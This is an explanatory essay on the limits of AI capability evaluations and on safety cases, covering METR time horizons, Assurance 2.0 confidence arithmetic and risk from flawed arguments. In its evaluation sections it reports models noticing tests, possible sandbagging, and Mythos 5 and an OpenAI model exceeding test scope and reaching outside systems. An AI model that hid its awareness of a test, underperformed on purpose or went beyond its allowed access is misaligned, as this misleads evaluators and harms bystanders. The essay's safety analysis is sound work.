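A test can't measure an ability beyond its hardest questions. METR rates AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the whole suite could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite contained few very long tasks and that the human times for those were often guesses.

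A company that had set a limit of 40 hours could not have known from that result whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

Building harder tests helps for a while. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, a suite with tasks up to four times as long as the best current AI model can handle lasts eight months. The new tests are also harder to build and mark. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for automating AI research as increasingly difficult to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are estimates. Open-ended tasks are harder to mark because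 someone has to judge, for example, whether a research idea is any good, while a computer can check whether a program runs.

METR's chart is more dependable for how fast time horizons are growing than for the horizon of any one AI model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Forecasters can tolerate these errors because the trend holds, but a company comparing one AI model with a limit needs an accurate horizon for that model.

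A margin measured in hours also gives different amounts of protection at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that requires its AI models to stay a factor of ten below a limit gets much less protection if the limit is 30 minutes than if it is 5 hours.

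### AI models that suspect a test

The statistics of clean trials assume the system behaves the same in tests as in use. Unlike a bridge, a recent AI model may well notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

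An AI model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes how well the model behaves, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audit, in which an automated judge rated whether signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a particular choice it made. The judge found such a connection in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no information about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

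A safety estimate can be much weaker than it looks if the AI model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other 120 trials reveal anything about its behaviour in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate there is then 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% that the full 3,000 seemed to support. Running more trials of the same kind would help only slowly, because 24 in every 25 would reveal nothing about real use.

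Even this calculation assumes that testers can identify the 120. Testers often look for suspicion in an AI model's written reasoning, but a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind the 96% figure, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

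An AI model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for capability tests than for tests of behaviour, since a model that is trying its best will show what it can do either way. The exception is a model that underperforms on purpose, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to do this, which would make capability tests least reliable for the models that most need testing.

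### What evaluations still establish

Evaluations are still useful, because these doubts mostly concern good results and a bad result remains informative. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in 2026, an earlier Anthropic AI model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the AI model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The test exposed a serious problem but did some harm to people who had no part in it, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

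In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to check whether Mythos 5 took its targets for part of the simulation, which could be a reason to dismiss the result. The model's reasoning often treated the targets as simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves much less credit, since the model may have had nothing to gain from behaving badly.

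Evaluations can also support a conclusion of "not capable enough" when an AI model falls far short of the limit. Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of five minutes and the limit is 40 hours, which is 480 times longer. Suppose also that every error makes the measured horizon too short. The human times are off by a factor of 2.3, failed human attempts add 47%, and better elicitation would lengthen the horizon tenfold. Correcting for all three multiplies the horizon by about 34, to just under three hours, which is still well below the limit. If the measured horizon were 12 hours, the same errors would allow a horizon of about 400 hours, so the test could not show whether the model was below the limit.

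Developers can base an inability argument on a shortfall of the first kind, and this is probably the most solid reassurance that testing alone can give. The argument works only if the danger depends on the ability tested. A small AI model trained on specialised biological data could have a very short time horizon for software and still be dangerous in a laboratory. The conclusion also applies only to the AI model as tested, so a company that later adds tools or further training has to test it again.

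## How a safety case argues from evidence to deployment

Suppose testers decide that an AI model would be worrying if it could solve 20 of 50 hacking problems, and it solves four. To treat that score as a reason to release the model, the company also has to assume that the 50 problems resemble real attacks, that its testers brought out the model's best performance, and that customers won't improve it much. In a safety case, the company writes down these assumptions, gives reasons for them, and uses them to argue that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

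According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system is presumed unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries had relied on design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking whether its system as a whole was safe.

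A company that follows its own safety framework can make the same mistake if it shows that its AI model stayed below every capability threshold but doesn't explain why those thresholds are low enough. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case has to justify the thresholds too.

### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the conclusion the company wants to establish. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. Their top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million a year. By the 3/n rule, nobody could confirm such a low figure by counting years without a disaster. The company therefore breaks the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, for instance that the model lacks some dangerous ability. It supports the lowest sub-claims with evidence, such as test results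 and reports from outside experts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the top claim.

A safety case also has a context, which covers who can use the AI model, with what tools and safeguards, and for how long. The sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the AI model improves by more than that, the company has to write a new case.

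A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if justified. Suppose a company claims that it can take its AI model offline within a day, and its evidence is a successful drill. A reviewer could challenge the claim directly by pointing to a real emergency in which the shutdown took a week, or challenge the evidence by showing that half the drill's records are missing. A reviewer could also accept that the drill went perfectly but object that executives will hesitate in a real emergency, when a shutdown would cost the company money. Reviewers need to look for all three kinds of doubt, because even sound evidence may not support the claim.

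### An example about cyberattacks

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template in 2024 for arguing that an AI model is not dangerous in the hands of hackers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in part of it with invented details to see how much confidence such an argument could earn. In simplified form, their version looks like this:

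- **Top claim:** Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - The AI system would give attackers no added help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards.
  - The AI system poses no risk of novel attacks.
    - The company would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within 7 days.
      - It would detect the attack within 1 day.
      - It would update the safety case within 5 days.
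      - It would take the AI system offline within 1 day.
    - A novel attack would not cause more than $1 billion of damage in 7 days.

The company can use capability evaluations to support the claim about conventional attacks. In the template, one piece of evidence is that the AI system scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities.

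Novel attacks are harder to rule out, because testers can't check for a kind of attack that nobody has invented. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for such attacks after deployment instead. The claim of "no risk of novel attacks" then depends on catching an attack quickly and on the damage staying below $1 billion, and many people would not call that "no risk".

The three time limits add up to seven days only if each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. If managers spend two days debating whether an alert is genuine, the total is nine days. Barrett and colleagues write the assumption that there are no gaps between steps into the case as a side-claim, a statement that has to be true for a step in the argument to work, so a reviewer can ask about it.

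The evidence for the $1 billion limit is that no past novel attack caused that much damage in the week after its detection. To rely on this evidence, the company has to argue for another side-claim, that attacks with AI will be similar. This side-claim is open to the same objection as the turkey's feeding record, because past attackers did not have AI's help.

The template lists eight defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues look closely at two, either of which would be enough to break the seven-day claim. Novel attacks launched without AI have gone undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on the one-day limit for detection. Companies may also be reluctant to follow their shutdown plans when under pressure to keep a system online.

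This is an inability argument, and it suits only AI models that are bad at hacking. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a model could do serious harm, its developer has to argue instead that the model is under control, that people can trust it not to do the harm, or that they can defer to other trustworthy AI systems that judge it safe.

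### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues assess their example with Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. It has three stages.

The company begins with the positive case, the argument that the system is safe. Each step from sub-claims to a higher claim has to be logically valid, meaning that the higher claim must be true if the sub-claims and side-claims are. The side-claim about delays is needed because, without it, the shutdown could take longer than a week even if all three time limits held.

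Evidence never guarantees a claim in this way, so reviewers have to judge whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as true. A high probability isn't sufficient, because reviewers may have believed the claim before they saw any evidence. One measure of how much the evidence contributed is

log [P(claim given evidence) / P(claim)]

If a test raises the probability of a claim from 95% to 96%, the ratio of the new probability to the old is about 1.01, and the test has added almost no support for the claim. If it raises the probability from 40% to 80%, the ratio is 2. Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how large the ratio must be, so the company and its reviewers have to choose a threshold that suits the danger.

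The next stage is to look for defeaters. People who write a safety case for their own company's product usually want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues think that is acceptable if other people try just as hard to make it fail. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because there is also a prosecutor. In their method, the people who wrote the case attack it first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on it then do the same, followed by outsiders. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to and including the top one.

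In the last stage, the company estimates the risk from each remaining doubt and decides openly whether to accept it. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult in their own example. Suppose the company has some doubt that its monitoring would detect a novel attack within a day. To accept that doubt, it has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do. But it was relying on monitoring because nobody could foresee what a novel attack would look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from an attack, but they don't develop the idea.

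### The risk claimed and the confidence in the claim

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a prediction from the confidence people should place in it. If a weather forecaster predicts a sunny day, and records show that one in 20 such forecasts is wrong, listeners can be 95% confident in the prediction. The distinction is easier to miss in a safety case, because the prediction is often a probability too.

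Suppose a company argues that the chance of a major attack using its AI model is below 1 in 100,000 a year, and reviewers are 95% confident that the argument is sound. The remaining 5% is the probability that the argument is unsound, not the probability of an attack. If the argument is unsound, the company has no good reason to believe the 1 in 100,000 figure, and the true risk could be far higher.

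A company can trade one of these numbers against the other. "This AI model poses no cyber risk" is a very strong claim, and few reviewers would have much confidence in an argument for it. They might have more confidence in an argument that the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability in the claim when the aim is to establish a number, because the engineers then have to justify it. If a company claims only that its model poses no "unacceptable cyber risk", a reader can't tell how much risk the company is claiming to rule out.

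### Why seven good steps may not be enough

To estimate confidence in the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues gave each part of the argument a probability. The figures are hypothetical.

| Step | The evidence establishes the claim | The side-claim about the evidence holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Update the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
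| Take the AI system offline within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh component is the side-claim that there are no delays between steps, with a probability of 80%. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways of combining the seven. The product method treats them as independent and multiplies them:

P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

This gives about 17%. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

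P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the formula gives minus 50%, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. The result is a lower bound that allows for the worst case, in which no two components ever fail together, so each doubt counts in full.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how probable the components would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven have the same probability, it must be about 99.3% under either method. The product method gives 0.993⁷, which is about 0.952. The other method adds the doubts, and seven doubts of about 0.7 percentage points total about 5 points, the most that 95% confidence allows.

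It is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% confident that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. The seven-day claim is also only part of the full case. If an argument had 50 necessary components, each held with 99.3% confidence, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.9% confidence in each component.

These methods can be too pessimistic. The seven-day claim can still be true when one component fails, for example if the company takes two days to detect an attack but updates the safety case in three. The components also have common causes, since a company with a large, well-run security team will probably do well at all three steps. Worse, the methods penalise thoroughness, because every assumption an author admits to lowers the total.

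Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the totals mean little in absolute terms and recommend using them for comparisons. In the example, resolving the doubt about detection raises confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdowns raises it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues combine such figures with estimates of how likely each doubt is to be justified and how much work investigating it would take. On that basis, they would investigate detection first. This seems a reasonable use of rough numbers, since a team with limited time has to choose which doubt to investigate first.

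In one set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence numerically and only one had a positive view. Many doubted that anyone could turn a judgement about evidence into a trustworthy number.

Barrett and colleagues tried to get such numbers from AI. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts of various kinds, estimate a probability, read a summary of the group's answers and estimate again. On 100 questions about past events, the panel's probabilities matched how often things happened more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated a 67% chance that companies' incentives discourage shutdowns, and repeated runs gave similar answers. But 50 copies of one AI model have much the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

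### When one argument can fail without sinking the case

High confidence in a claim is easier to reach if a company has two separate arguments for it and either would be enough. Suppose reviewers have 80% confidence in each argument and the two fail independently. If the case needs both arguments, the reviewers' confidence in the claim is 64%. If either is enough, it is 96%, because both fail only 4% of the time. If each argument has seven components that must all hold, reviewers need about 96.4% confidence in each component for the claim to reach 95%, compared with 99.3% if there were only one argument.

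Independent arguments are hard to find. Two arguments may both assume that the testers brought out the AI model's full ability, and if they didn't, both fail. If half of each argument's 20% chance of failure comes from a shared flaw like this, the two together give about 89% confidence in the claim, and adding more arguments with the same flaw could never raise it above 90%. Butler and Finelli made much the same objection to engineers who assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail together.

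Barrett and colleagues describe a way to judge how much a second piece of evidence adds to the first. The probability of the claim changes by a factor of

P(second evidence given the claim and the first evidence) / P(second evidence given the first evidence)

Suppose the first test leaves reviewers 60% confident in a claim. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, a model that passed one has a 90% chance of passing the other whether or not the claim is true, so a second pass leaves their confidence at 60%. A different kind of test might have a 90% chance of a pass if the claim is true but only 72% overall. A pass would then multiply their confidence by 90/72, or 1.25, raising it to 75%. A company that wants more confidence should therefore look for evidence that could easily have gone against the claim. For detecting attacks, Barrett and colleagues suggest combining automated monitoring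 of criminals' chat groups with intelligence shared by companies' security teams, which helps to the extent that each source catches attacks the other misses.

### Paperwork and one-sided argument

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger of fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe. The people responsible had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was also less relevant than it seemed, because engineers had added air-to-air refuelling after the aircraft entered service.

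Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues list her among several critics who think safety cases can create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Serious accidents are rare, so it would take a long time to find out whether companies that write safety cases have fewer. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but their opinion is weak evidence, since the Nimrod's safety case probably had defenders too.

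The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 is meant to address this, and it sometimes works. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

But most companies review safety cases less rigorously than the comparison with a courtroom suggests. A prosecutor doesn't work for the defendant and can demand documents. An internal reviewer works for the same company as the people who wrote the safety case, and may be criticising a product that everyone is waiting to launch. An outside reviewer is freer to object but often sees only what the company chooses to share.

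### Starting before the system exists

Safety engineers complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that in aviation and similar industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In AI, most of the published proposals concern the moment of deployment. The developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found no sufficiently serious problems. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that nobody would accept the absence of crashes in testing as the main argument for an aircraft's safety.

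For an AI model, starting earlier could mean changing the training so that it learns less about biological weapons, or weighing the risks of a new type of model before building it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the original cyber template, saying that it rests the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues' longer version supplies an argument, and most of the weaknesses they found are in the part they added. This supports the criticism, because nobody could see the weak steps until they were written down.

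Nobody can predict how a change in training will affect an AI model nearly as well as aircraft engineers can predict how a thicker wing will affect an aircraft. This also weakens the argument from testing. Littlewood and Strigini found that a clean test record needs support from some independent reason to expect reliability, and training decisions are one of the few places where a developer could find one.

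### Whether anyone can finish one

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will manage to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are strong enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Feakins and colleagues say he also thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to safety cases written at the end of it.

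That is a fair answer about reasoning, but it doesn't help with the deadline. Starting earlier means more work, and the 99.3% result suggests that even a lot of work might not be enough. A better reply is that an unfinished safety case can still be useful if nobody presents it as finished. A company that has 17% confidence in its seven-day claim has learned that it shouldn't rely on catching attackers within a week. It could release the AI model to fewer people, or wait. Greenblatt's doubt is a stronger objection to a policy that requires a high-assurance case before any deployment, because companies that can't meet the requirement will be tempted to lower the standard and still call their safety cases high-assurance.

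More time might not solve the problem either. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that safety engineers' methods run into unsolved scientific questions as soon as anyone applies them to a highly capable AI system. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system has to be safe, usually concentrating on harm from its intended use. But a general-purpose AI model has no clear intended use, and the cyber case is meant to address misuse.

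### Dissent and vetoes at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from rewards. eWeek reported that an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documents before any frontier run of this kind continues. This partly answers the complaint that AI developers start this work too late. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

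*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that the guidelines also require a dissent report. Once the safety case is written, another staff member writes this report, identifying flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research head or vice-president, and each reviewer can veto the run. If a problem later emerges that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the senior managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September.

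Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote if the main worry is approving a bad case. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If their judgements are independent, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, while a majority will spot it only 50% of the time. The reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so the real advantage is smaller. The dissent report may matter more than the vetoes, because it gives all three reviewers a document that the training team didn't write.

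The value of a dissent report depends on whether its writer feels free to be blunt. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account, and they acknowledge that others are circulating. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a staff member who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs might well write a milder report.

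### Testing the people who sign

Even a sound safety case may not help an executive who approves it without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues (2026) propose requiring decision-makers to show that they understand what they are signing. Each would write a personal statement claiming to understand four things well enough to decide: the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision that way. They would support the claim by showing that they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it, and revise their view. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

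In the cyberattack example, an examiner might ask what happens if detection takes three days instead of one. An executive who understands the argument would reply that the total is now nine days, so the company can no longer rely on the evidence that damage stays below $1 billion in the first seven days. An executive who had read only a summary might say two extra days sounds acceptable.

The researchers tried the method on an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They were able to devise suitable tests, and trying to explain the system led them to improve both the system and the safety argument. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so it isn't known whether they would separate executives who understand a safety case from those who have rehearsed the answers.

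## Allowing for the chance that the risk analysis is wrong

An executive who understands a safety case perfectly can still be misled, because its argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out in *Probing the Improbable* how much this matters when the claimed risk is tiny. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Even a careful argument probably has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a serious mistake, so the possible mistake may deserve more attention than the calculated risk.

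### The formula

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the one. This gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". A risk report supplies only P(X | A).

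Suppose a company's analysts claim that a deployment has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the claim, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw.

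If the analysts spent six months refining their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total risk would only fall from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000. If they spent that time halving the chance of a flaw in their argument, it would fall to 0.6 in 100,000. Past a certain point, having somebody else check the argument by different means is far more useful than refining the estimate further.

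*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the risk of disaster from a particle collider at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even if the physicist's argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 1 in 10¹⁸, which is more than 10²² times the physicist's figure.

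The correction hardly matters for larger risks. With the same doubts, a claimed risk of 10% becomes 9.9%. But it matters a great deal for AI companies that want to claim a risk below 1 in 10 million a year, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If the argument for that claim has a 1% chance of being flawed, the claim can't hold unless the risk in the flawed case is below 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Theory, model and calculation

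Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model that says which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

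If those probabilities are 99%, 95% and 98%, the argument has about a 92% chance of being sound. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "true". Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is slightly wrong but accurate enough to predict the paths of most asteroids.

A case for deploying an AI model might rest on the theory that if the model fails a task in testing, it can't do that task for users. The risk model might leave out a type of attacker. A bug in the program that marks the tests might make the calculation wrong.

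Calculation errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In the hospital studies that Ord and colleagues reviewed, staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. The underlying theory can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which was unknown when he made the estimate.

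Ord and colleagues estimate how often whole arguments are flawed from how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted.

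This evidence is fairly indirect. Some retractions are for fraud, and a rounding error in a medical paper often doesn't change its conclusion. Nobody has a comparable record for safety cases. The figures make it unreasonable to assume that an argument has a one in a million chance of being flawed, but a company can't use them to work out whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities had to evacuate 236 islanders, and fallout contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the closed area. One fisherman died that September.

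Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a model error. In their account, the designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of lithium-7, the more common natural form of lithium, and those reactions supplied most of the explosion's energy. This was the usual explanation for decades, but it appears to be wrong. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Their colleagues at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate software.

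The old story was believable because nobody had studied the relevant lithium-7 reaction in detail before the test, and by July 1954 the estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, was more than six times the figure published in March. Bates and Chadwick suspect that something else in the original calculations was wrong, perhaps the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

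Ord and colleagues' broader point still holds after the correction. Expert physicists with every reason to be careful were wrong by a factor of two, and other experts then repeated a mistaken explanation of the error. But the neat classification no longer holds up, because people may know that an analysis failed without knowing whether the theory, the model or the calculation was wrong.

### How physicists argued that a collider was safe

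Some people have worried that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for example by making strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of the same. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, one influential analysis put this risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

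The case for safety did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. But even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone around to discuss it would be on a planet that had survived by luck. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

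The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which also began with cosmic rays, was better protected against this kind of mistake. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes. But they acknowledged that new particles made by cosmic rays would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while those made in the collider would be slower and might stay. This difference mattered most for microscopic black holes, which the LHC could produce according to a few speculative theories.

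Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with it in layers:

1. Any such black hole should decay almost instantly, according to basic principles of quantum physics.
2. If it didn't decay, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both are still here.
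3. If it was stable and also neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died, or similar black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano were confident that the black holes would decay, but they assumed otherwise so that they could test safety without relying on decay. They also left room for error within the last layer. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave normally. Growth is too slow to matter if that distance is below about 20 nanometres, and the surviving stars rule out stable black holes if it is above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap so much that either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without opening a gap between them.

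Ord and colleagues praised this structure but didn't think it was enough. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no reason to assume it was that low without further argument. A physicist might reply that 0.15% is already very high for a disaster that requires several well-tested principles to fail at once, and no data can settle that disagreement.

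The safety argument also applied only to the machine it was written for. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) examines a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and finds that the astronomical arguments change considerably at higher energies, so physicists would have to redo the analysis. Similarly, an AI company with a sound safety case for one model would have to redo its analysis when it builds a more capable one.

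### Where does the risk given a flaw come from?

The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A). In the example, the reviewers said one in a thousand, but they might have said almost anything. With a claimed risk of one in a million and a 1% chance of a flaw, their choice makes this much difference:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk, in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
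| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
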